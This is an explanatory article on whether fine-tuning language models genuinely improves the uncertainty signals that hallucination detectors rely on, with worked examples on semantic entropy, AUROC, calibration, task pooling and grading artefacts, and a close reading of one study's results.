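# Does fine-tuning improve the uncertainty estimates behind hallucination detection, or only fit dataset patterns?

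## Three explanations for a higher detection score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer factual questions fluently whether they are right or wrong. Researchers call the wrong answers hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that is meant to be higher when the answer is wrong, so that an application can withhold the answer, pass it to a person or look up the fact. Many detectors base this score on the uncertainty of the answering model, which is the model that wrote the answer. When a model has little information about a question, it tends to spread its probabilities over several answers and to give different answers on repeated attempts.

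Developers also fine-tune language models, meaning they train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples from a particular task. This can make the model's errors easier to detect even when it makes nearly as many of them. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on three question sets with low-rank methods. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, while the average gain in detection reached 14.2 points for one detector. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 as chance.

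A detection score could rise after fine-tuning for three reasons. The models' uncertainty may have improved, it may be unchanged but easier to read, or the system may have learned which questions in one dataset tend to get wrong answers. Anyone who wants to use a detector on their own questions needs to know which of these happened.

The errors at issue here are answer-level hallucinations, meaning answers that are wrong or unsupported when checked against reference answers or a supplied source. These errors can have quite different origins. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and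 a wrong variant on the next. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data instead repeats the same error every time. Detectors that look for disagreement between attempts can catch the confabulation, but they score the repeated misconception as a confident answer.

### How the detectors work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cheapest detectors use these probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that make up an answer y to a question x gives the sequence probability:

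P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

The simplest uncertainty score in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) is 1 − P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. This score tends to be higher for longer answers. If every token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.27 and a ten-token answer scores 0.65. Perplexity, exp(−(1/L) ln P(y | x)), averages the log-probability over the answer's L tokens, so it is 1.11 for both.

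However, averaging does not remove the effect of wording. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) illustrate this by adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each gets a lower probability than the original option had, even though the model's confidence in the fact has not fallen. The same splitting occurs in free text, where every answer has many such synonyms.

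Token entropy accounts for the alternatives that the model did not write. At each position, it computes H = −Σ p ln p over the whole vocabulary, then averages H over the answer. H is zero when one token has all the probability and large when the distribution is flat. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives an example: after "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer", whereas after "John Smith is a", many professions remain plausible. A related score, predictive entropy, samples several complete answers and averages their negative log-probabilities. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that both scores conflate uncertainty about an answer's meaning with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

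Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, tries to separate meaning from phrasing. It starts by sampling several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments. An auxiliary language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?". The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group C, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes the entropy over groups:

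SE(x) = −Σ P(C | x) ln P(C | x)

When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can approximate P(C | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well.

Implementations of semantic entropy group answers differently, which is easy to overlook because they share a name. Farquhar and colleagues settled on GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) keeps the two-way rule but uses a smaller model, roberta-large-mnli, because another common choice would not run in its software environment. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses no entailment test. Instead, a separate model turns each answer into a vector, and answers share a group when the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.75. A change in how a model phrases its answers can therefore affect one version of semantic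 entropy more than another.

SelfCheckGPT also uses samples but does not group them. It takes one main response and measures how well the samples support it. Manakul and colleagues designed it for single sentences in passages written by GPT-3, with 20 samples for each passage. In one variant, an entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the score is the average over samples. In another, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, and the score is the average of its verdicts, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. Five "no" and 15 "yes" verdicts give a score of 0.25. For short factual answers, Hu and colleagues apply the method to the whole answer instead of a single sentence.

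A linear probe bypasses the output altogether. As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers (3,072 of them in the smallest Llama model that Hu and colleagues tested). The probe is a logistic regression on that vector:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b are learned from graded answers. Hu and colleagues train a probe on every layer, pick the layer that does best on one half of a held-out set, and report its result on the other half. Unlike the detectors above, which need no labels to produce a score, a probe has to be trained on graded answers. During that training, it can also learn patterns in the dataset that have little to do with uncertainty.

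### Two practices called fine-tuning

The literature uses "fine-tuning" for two procedures that affect detection differently. One adapts the answering model to a task by training it to produce reference answers to questions. The training data don't mark which of the model's own answers were wrong. Researchers run an ordinary detector, such as semantic entropy, on the model before and after tuning and compare the AUROC values. But the tuned model writes new answers, so the two values are computed on different sets of right and wrong answers.

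In the other procedure, researchers collect a model's answers, grade them right or wrong, and train a detector to predict the grade. Kapoor and colleagues compare three designs. The first, their probe, is a small neural network that reads the last layer of a frozen language model. The second also lets the features inside the language model change during training, and the third does the same but frames the task as a question about whether the answer is correct. Earlier, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. In this kind of training, every label carries information about what errors look like in that dataset, and the training rewards whatever predicts those errors.

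In both procedures, training can update all of the model's weights (full-parameter fine-tuning) or only a small addition to them (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training about 197,000 numbers instead of 9.4 million. According to earlier work reviewed in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024), such small updates are often enough because pre-trained models can adapt to a task within a small subspace of their parameters.

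### What may have improved

**Better internal uncertainty.** Internal uncertainty is the information inside the answering model about how likely its answer is to be wrong. Fine-tuning might add to this information. For example, a model that used to put 90% of its probability on a guessed date might, after training, spread that probability over several dates when it lacks good evidence for any of them, and still concentrate it on one date when it has good evidence. People usually mean this when they say a model has become more aware of what it does not know.

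If fine-tuning does improve the model's uncertainty estimates, the improvement should show up on new factual questions and should not depend much on the form of the answers. It should also appear across several detector families and in a new probe trained on the hidden states. The improvement might be real but narrow. Training on trivia could improve a model's uncertainty estimates for trivia but not for arithmetic, so a failure on a very different task is weak evidence against this explanation.

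**A readout gain.** The internal uncertainty may also stay exactly as it was while the outputs become easier to interpret. Semantic entropy shows how. Suppose that a model gives ten equally weighted answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", of which seven mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Now suppose that four of the seven say just "Canberra", and the other three add that the city was purpose-built as the capital. The long answers entail the short ones, but the short ones do not entail the detail about the building of the city. A strict two-way test therefore splits the seven into groups of four and three, and the entropy becomes

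−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats.

The model favours Canberra as strongly as it did before. The extra 0.48 nats come entirely from phrasing.

This matters for detection because AUROC depends on how answers rank against each other. If the model gets another question wrong and its samples split 5, 3 and 2 over three meanings, the entropy is 1.03. With correct grouping, this wrong answer correctly scores above the right one about Canberra, which has an entropy of 0.80. The faulty split reverses the order. If fine-tuning teaches the model to reply with only the name of the city, the seven samples fall back into one group, the correct order returns and AUROC rises, with no change in how the model divides its probability between the three cities.

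Such errors occur in practice. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, gave the full date in some samples and only the year in another. Their method put the two in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Over 30 combinations of tasks and models, entropy computed without grouping by meaning had an average AUROC of 0.691, and semantic entropy had 0.790. Changing the readout, without changing any answering model's weights, thus made a difference of about ten points, which is in the range of the gains from fine-tuning.

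A readout gain should depend on the form of the answers. It should persist on a new dataset if the tuned model still gives short, uniform answers and the original model would have varied its wording. It should mostly vanish on a lettered multiple-choice test, where each option is a single token and the wording cannot vary. A format control changes the form of the answers without changing the weights, for example by prompting for short answers. If the prompt does make the answers uniform, this control should recover much of the gain in the original model.

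The remaining possibility is that the system has learned **a dataset pattern**, a feature of one dataset's questions, answers or labels that predicts errors there without reflecting what the model knows. For example, half the questions in a test set might ask for a year and half for a country, and the model might get 60% of the years wrong but only 20% of the countries. A detector that gives every year question the same high score and every country question the same low score would then have an AUROC of 0.71, even though it uses no information about individual answers. On a dataset where the error rates are reversed, its AUROC would be 0.29, well below chance.

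Detector training can easily produce such shortcuts, because a detector that uses them fits its labels better. Farquhar and colleagues note that supervised detectors in general learn patterns from example errors and rely on those patterns holding for future questions. In their experiments, a logistic regression on hidden states did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Task adaptation could produce a shortcut less directly. If the training data contains widely varying years but mostly the same few countries, the model may learn to spread its probability on every question about a year, and a detector will then treat all of those answers as doubtful.

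Such a gain should shrink or disappear when the new dataset lacks the pattern, and a question-only baseline, a predictor given the question but nothing from the answering model, should score close to the detector on the original data. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge an intermediate possibility, that a model trained to predict its own success could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" instead of whether it knows the answer. Obscure questions are hard in most datasets and for most models, so a detector that has learned to recognise obscurity may transfer quite well without carrying any information specific to the answering model. Success on new data therefore does not by itself establish better internal uncertainty.

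The explanations also apply somewhat differently to the two kinds of fine-tuning. Training a probe on a frozen model cannot change the model's internal uncertainty, so any genuine gain must come from the probe extracting information that was already there. If training instead alters the features inside the scoring model, that model may also learn to compute something new.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A single task-adaptation run could make answers more uniform, teach the model which question types are risky in the training set, and change its internal uncertainty. One effect can also raise the detection score while another lowers it. If more uniform answers add eight points of AUROC and a loss of internal information removes three, the score rises by five even though the model's uncertainty has become worse, and someone who looks only at the score will conclude that it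 has improved.

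## What AUROC and calibration error can and cannot show

Most experiments on fine-tuning and detection report AUROC, and some also report calibration error. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the answers. Calibration error measures how far the detector's scores, read as probabilities, are from the observed error rates.

### Ranking and calibration

Over all pairs of one wrong and one right answer, AUROC is the share in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

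AUROC = P(s_wrong > s_right) + ½ P(s_wrong = s_right)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare semantic entropy, which is in nats, with a probe that outputs probabilities. *OpenHalDet* uses AUROC as the primary metric for its 16 detectors. Because AUROC combines all possible thresholds into one number, a tuned model can have a higher AUROC than its base model and still catch fewer errors at the threshold an application uses. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that when groups have different score distributions, their AUROCs weight different thresholds, which matters when a single threshold applies to all of the groups.

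Calibration concerns scores that are meant as probabilities. If a detector gives each of a set of answers a 70% chance of being wrong, about 70% of them should turn out wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap over the bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number, o_b is the share of answers in the bin that are wrong, and p_b is their average predicted probability.

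ECE depends on how predictions are binned. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same number of predictions in each. Calibration errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a predicted error probability of 0.62 and 70% of them are wrong, while the other half have 0.68 and 60% are wrong. Both averages are 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Small bins can instead inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated detector gives 100 answers a probability of 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04 between the predicted and actual error rates. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) warn that such biases can differ between models, so a small difference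 in ECE between a base model and its tuned version is weak evidence that tuning changed calibration.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

BS = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

If we group the answers that share the same prediction p_k, the score splits exactly into three terms:

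BS = Σ_k (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ_k (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, calibration, is zero when every prediction equals the error rate o_k in its group. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, is large when the groups have very different error rates. The base-rate term depends only on the overall error rate ō. A lower Brier score is better, and a change in any of the three terms can lower it. For example, a model that makes fewer errors will usually have a lower base-rate term (if fewer than half its answers were wrong to begin with).

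A detector's calibration can change a lot while its ranking of answers stays the same. Suppose a detector gives 500 answers a score of 0.99, and 80% of them are wrong. It gives another 500 a score of 0.60, and 20% of them are wrong. Replacing 0.99 with 0.80 and 0.60 with 0.20 makes each score match the share of wrong answers in its group. This rescaling is monotone, meaning that it keeps the order of the scores.

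| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.295 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.258 | 0.160 |
| Calibration term | 0.098 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Base-rate term | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The rescaling removes all of the calibration error but does not make the detector any better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Before the rescaling, the detector already ranked answers usefully, but its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Conversely, a predictor that gives every answer the overall error rate has an ECE of zero but cannot rank answers, so its AUROC is 0.5.

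Calibration and AUROC can also change separately in language models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human preferences looked badly calibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. When they asked models to judge their own answers, adding examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. A rise in calibration error after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost information about its errors, since rescaling its probabilities may recover all of that information.

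However, temperature scaling can change AUROC slightly, because it is not always a monotone rescaling of the detector's score. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant τ before turning them into probabilities. With two options, this preserves the ranking of answers across questions by confidence, but with three it may not. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one question and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 on another. With τ = 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second answer now ranks above the first.

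### Pooling tasks with different error rates

As the example of years and countries showed, a detector can score above chance with no information about individual answers. It can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in each of two tasks, and 90% are wrong in task A and 20% in task B. A detector that uses only the task gives every answer in A a score of 0.9 and every answer in B a score of 0.2. Its calibration error is zero, both overall and within each task.

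The two tasks together have 1,100 wrong and 900 right answers, which makes 990,000 pairs:

| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | 0.5 (all ties) | 45,000 |
| A | B | 900 × 800 = 720,000 | 1 | 720,000 |
| B | A | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 200 × 800 = 160,000 | 0.5 (all ties) | 80,000 |

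The pooled AUROC is 845,000 / 990,000 = 0.854, but the AUROC within each task is 0.5. The pooled Brier score does not reveal the problem either. It is 0.125, which is the calibration term (0) minus the resolution (0.1225) plus the base-rate term (0.2475). The resolution comes entirely from the difference between the tasks and is zero within each one.

For any number of groups, the pooled value is a weighted sum:

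AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h u_g v_h A_gh

Here u_g is the share of all wrong answers that come from group g, v_h is the share of all right answers that come from group h, and A_gh is the probability that a random wrong answer from g gets a higher score than a random right answer from h. When g = h, A_gh is the within-group AUROC. When g ≠ h, it compares answers across groups, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), which studies biased labels in clinical data, calls it xAUC. In the example, one between-group term covers 73% of all pairs.

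Pooled AUROC can also hide good detection within groups when scores are not comparable between them. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks perfectly within each group but whose level depends almost entirely on the group. With three groups of equal size, each half wrong, its pooled AUROC is only 0.67. Subtracting each group's offset would raise it to 1. This gain requires a separate rescaling for each group, since one rescaling applied to all scores cannot produce it.

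Movahhedrad and colleagues also checked how often the mixture of tasks can reverse a comparison between real detectors. They used 11,019 answers from Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks, which the LM-Polygraph benchmark had released with scores from 35 uncertainty methods. For each of the 595 pairs of methods, they chose which method to favour using half of the data and checked the result on the other half. In 239 pairs, the favoured method won within every task on the second half, but for 66 of these, some mixture of the same tasks made it lose overall. In one case, sequence probability beat a score based on agreement between sampled answers by at least 1.4 points in every task, and by 8.0 points overall with the tasks in equal proportions, but a different mixture put it 7.9 points behind.

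All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues gave each method the same score distribution in every task, so differences in score level between tasks had caused them. The exact count depends on the data and on how answers are graded, though. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 held in the second half under all three grading methods. One of those methods had marked conversational answers wrong unless they matched the reference string exactly.

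A pooled AUROC is the right measure for an application that uses one score across several tasks, where it is useful to know that arithmetic answers are usually wrong. But if fine-tuning raises the uncertainty scores of all arithmetic answers and lowers those of all trivia answers, the pooled AUROC will improve even if the scores are no better at separating right from wrong answers within either task. In the RAGTruth benchmark, too, the type of task alone helps predict which answers are unsupported. Reporting AUROC separately for each task removes this effect, but only for groups that someone has labelled, and a trivia dataset may not label its question types.

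### Fine-tuning changes which answers are wrong

A base model and its tuned version make different errors, even on the same task and questions. Ashukha and colleagues conclude that AUROCs for error detection cannot be compared directly between models because their errors differ. They wrote about image classifiers, but the argument carries over to language models. For example, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model T5 to improve its calibration and tested it on a multiple-choice question about which process produces oxygen and sugar. Tuning changed the model's answer as well as its confidence, from respiration with a probability of 1.00 to photosynthesis with 0.83.

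*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) takes the opposite view, that AUROC can be compared safely between datasets because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the base rate. This is true if the error rate changes but the score distributions of right and wrong answers each stay the same. For example, duplicating every wrong answer does not change AUROC. But fine-tuning can change the kind of errors as well as their number, and then the argument no longer applies.

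Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong. A detector separates 300 of the errors from the right answers with an AUROC of 0.8, and the other 100 have the same score distribution as the right answers. The overall AUROC is

(300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.725.

Fine-tuning now turns 30 of the 100 indistinguishable errors into right answers, and for the sake of the example no score changes at all. The new value is

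(300 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.5) / 370 = 0.743.

AUROC rises by almost two points because the model no longer makes some of the errors that the detector could not separate from correct answers. If the 30 corrections had instead come at random from the 300 separable errors, AUROC would have fallen to 0.705, because 30 correct answers would have the high scores of errors. Accuracy rises by three points in both cases.

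The change in accuracy also understates how many answers switched between right and wrong. If 50 of the indistinguishable errors become right, 50 previously right answers become wrong, and the new errors get scores like those of the 300 separable ones, AUROC rises to 0.763. Accuracy stays at 60%, even though 100 answers have switched. Detecting these switches requires comparing the grades question by question.

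Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found a much larger effect in a related setting. They fine-tuned a model on pairs of better and worse responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A response succeeded only if it put its answer in a prescribed format and met the task's other condition. A separate scorer checked the format. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, but the format scorer's AUROC, measured against overall success, fell from 0.919 to 0.506.

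The scorer separated successful responses from format failures almost equally well before and after fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.995. But the tuned model almost always got the format right, so the share of failures with a correct format rose from 16% to 96%, and the scorer had no information about those failures. Even a perfect format checker's AUROC would have dropped from 0.922 to 0.519. A format scorer is much narrower than a hallucination detector, and few fine-tuning runs will change the mix of errors this much. Still, the case shows that AUROC can fall sharply while the model improves and the detector stays as good as it was.

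Changed answers could explain part of the AUROC gain that Hu and colleagues report. On the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, fewer than 10% of answers were wrong, and low-rank tuning raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. If a model got 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and had an AUROC of 0.70, correcting 16 errors that its scores could not distinguish from correct answers would raise AUROC to about 0.74, a gain of 4 points. The largest average gain on SQuAD was 14.2 points, so such corrections would leave most of it unexplained. Changed answers could still contribute more if many went from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong. Cross-scoring, in which the original and tuned models score the same fixed set of answers, would remove this uncertainty.

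The comparison is still useful to a developer choosing between two complete systems, because AUROC on each system's own answers indicates how well that system's errors can be caught.

### Precision, recall and the error rate

When errors are rare, researchers often also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. Hu and colleagues emphasise it for SQuAD because they consider it more informative about a small class of errors.

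Precision depends on the error rate. Consider a detector that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 320 wrong and 120 right answers, for a precision of 0.73. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 80 wrong and 180 right answers, and precision falls to 0.31. The detector separates wrong answers from right ones equally well in both cases. The AUPR of random guessing roughly equals the error rate, so it also falls, from 0.4 to 0.1.

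As a result, AUPR can rise because detection improves or because the model makes more errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that differences in AUPR between models on one dataset are typically similar in size to the differences in their classification performance, which makes the cause hard to identify. Hu and colleagues report that low-rank fine-tuning also improved detection on SQuAD as measured by AUPR. More errors cannot explain this gain, because the tuned models made slightly fewer errors and so started from a lower baseline. The changed-answers problem remains, because AUPR is also computed on each model's own errors.

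### Whether hallucination benchmarks measure hallucination

All of these measures assume that the labels are correct and that a detector can score well only by detecting errors. Recent work questions both assumptions.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests the correctness labels used to compute AUROC. Many experiments grade an answer by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference, and count the answer as wrong if it scores below a threshold such as 0.3. The study regraded the answers of two open models with GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The study reports this drop of 0.268 as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama on TriviaQA, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

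Three people also graded 200 of the Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which the two grading methods disagreed. Their grades agreed with the language model's far more often than with ROUGE's. Answer length explains some of ROUGE's errors. Responses of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were correct, so any detector whose scores rise with length looked better than it was.

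This is a serious problem for experiments on fine-tuning, because training on short reference answers makes a model's answers shorter and closer to the reference wording. The ROUGE grade for a correct answer can then change from "wrong" to "right" even though its content is the same. *The Illusion of Progress* found a similar effect from prompting alone. Adding five examples of the expected format to the prompt reduced the average gap between the two grading methods for one detector on Llama from 16.7% to 4.2%. Hu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by grading with GPT-5-mini, whose grades matched those of a panel of five people on 99 of 100 TriviaQA answers.

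A dataset's prompts can also reveal the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. A simple comparison of word frequencies between the hallucinated and reference texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these, HaluEval, and 0.69 to 0.89 on the other three. This comparison explained 81% of the variation in the methods' AUROC on those four datasets, but 8% on the two without an answer in the prompt.

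The comparison uses the reference answer, which detectors do not normally have. It therefore shows that the prompt contains enough information to recover the labels, and the correlation suggests, but does not prove, that detectors use that information. Results were much lower on the two remaining datasets. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and only probes trained on graded answers were reliably above chance on HaluBench. These lower results may not apply to a model's own answers. RAGTruth's expert labels cover a fixed set of answers, so they cannot be used to grade new answers from each of the study's twelve models, and a model may well be uncertain in different ways about text it did not write. Hu and colleagues' experiments do not have the prompt problem, because their models generate every answer freely.

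In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that "I don't know" should not be graded as a hallucination, because it expresses uncertainty and so warns the reader. In a survey of 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, 23 agreed that expressions of uncertainty should be kept separate from hallucinations, but only four said their own work had done so. *The Illusion of Progress*, for instance, counts refusals as hallucinations.

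Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many paraphrases. They sorted the questions that the models first got wrong into three groups: those answered correctly under another phrasing, those never answered correctly but with at least one uncertain reply, and those with only confident errors. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors gave an average score of 0.57 to the uncertain group and 0.42 to the confident errors. The detectors missed 31% of the uncertain group and 50% of the confident errors, though results varied widely between detectors.

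Kim and colleagues treat the high scores for the uncertain group as a failure, which follows from their definition. But they put a question in that group if even one paraphrase of it gets an uncertain reply, so some of the answers that the detectors scored may have sounded confident. A high score for those answers could reflect real uncertainty that the wording did not show. The result does show that an AUROC over all errors depends on how many of them come with signs of doubt. Ordinary question-answering datasets train a model to always answer. If a tuned model stops saying "I don't know" and guesses instead, its AUROC may fall because the easiest errors to flag are gone, even if it has as much information about its own errors as before.

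## Experiments that fine-tune the answering model

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, separately on each of three question sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open require a model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, each model trained on 2,500 questions and then answered about 2,000 others from the same set. The study's "base" models are chat models, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions.

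For each model and question set, Hu and colleagues compared the original model with three versions fine-tuned using low-rank methods: LoRA, DoRA (which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately) and PiSSA (which builds its low-rank matrices from the strongest components of the original weights). They scored the answers with seven detectors. Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a degree score compare ten sampled answers per question, and the degree score measures how similar those samples are to each other. Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy and predictive entropy use token probabilities.

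Accuracy rose by at most 6.1 points. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, averaged over the three low-rank methods. Each cell shows the lowest and highest value among the three models.

| Detector | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.9 to 6.5 | 3.8 to 9.5 | 5.9 to 10.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 2.0 to 5.5 | 1.9 to 10.4 | 5.5 to 14.2 |
| Degree score | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.0 to 7.3 | 1.5 to 11.7 |
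| Sequence probability | 6.8 to 10.7 | 6.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 to 8.5 |
| Perplexity | 0.9 to 8.2 | 2.7 to 10.0 | 5.1 to 8.3 |
| Mean token entropy | −3.9 to 3.4 | −2.1 to 3.8 | 5.5 to 8.7 |
| Predictive entropy | 1.4 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 5.3 | −5.0 to 0.2 |

Sequence probability and the detectors that compare samples improved in almost every case. Results for token entropy were mixed. On the memory sets, mean token entropy became a worse detector for Llama and Qwen but a better one for Mistral. On SQuAD, it improved for all three models, but predictive entropy got worse for two of them.

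Some of these averages are uncertain. Hu and colleagues used several random seeds only for the three sampling detectors, and those results sometimes varied widely. For Llama on SQuAD, the degree score had an AUROC of 0.713 before tuning and 0.738 (standard deviation 0.082) after DoRA. For Llama on TriviaQA, however, the gains for semantic entropy held at three sampling temperatures and three LoRA ranks.

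Full-parameter fine-tuning gave a similar pattern, so the effect does not require a low-rank update. With one run per model and question set, scores rose by 5.4 to 14.2 points for semantic entropy, 2.5 to 16.4 for SelfCheckGPT and 4.5 to 12.8 for sequence probability. The score for mean token entropy fell in three of the nine cases.

Hu and colleagues also cite higher AUPR as support for the full-parameter result, but for Mistral it may mostly reflect more wrong answers, since AUPR rises with the error rate. On TriviaQA, full tuning gave Mistral a much higher AUPR for semantic entropy than LoRA did (0.843 against 0.696) but a lower AUROC (0.842 against 0.879). The other detectors show the same pattern.

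The treatment of refusals could also inflate the gains on NQ-Open. Hu and colleagues dropped every question that a model declined to answer. The original Llama declined 106 of 1,805 questions and its low-rank versions declined at most three, so the tuned models were scored on about 100 questions that were excluded for the original. If a tuned model answers these questions wrongly and with high uncertainty, the errors are easy to detect. Suppose that the original gives 850 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 and that tuning adds 100 wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. The overall AUROC becomes (850 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.90) / 950 = 0.721, a gain of about two points with no improvement on the questions the original answered. The models almost never refused on SQuAD, where the largest gains occurred, so refusals are unlikely to explain those gains.

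### The probe results

If tuning had improved the models' internal uncertainty, a new probe trained on the tuned model's hidden states should usually predict errors better. Hu and colleagues' probes improved on TriviaQA, though by less than 0.1 points on average for Mistral, and got worse on NQ-Open for all three models. On SQuAD, the result depended on the model. The table compares the probe with semantic entropy, again averaging tuned values over the three low-rank methods.

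| Model and question set | Semantic entropy, original | Semantic entropy, tuned | Probe, original | Probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.726 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.866 |
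| Llama, SQuAD | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.710 | 0.755 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.741 |

In six of the nine rows, semantic entropy on the tuned model ends up within three points of the probe on the original model, which is consistent with a readout gain. For example, with Mistral on NQ-Open, the probe reached 0.775 before tuning, while semantic entropy rose from 0.705 before tuning to 0.770 after.

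The match is suggestive but not conclusive, because part of the probe's AUROC may come from dataset patterns, and the original and tuned columns cover different errors. For Llama on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the probe itself improved by more than four points, so the hidden states may contain more information after tuning.

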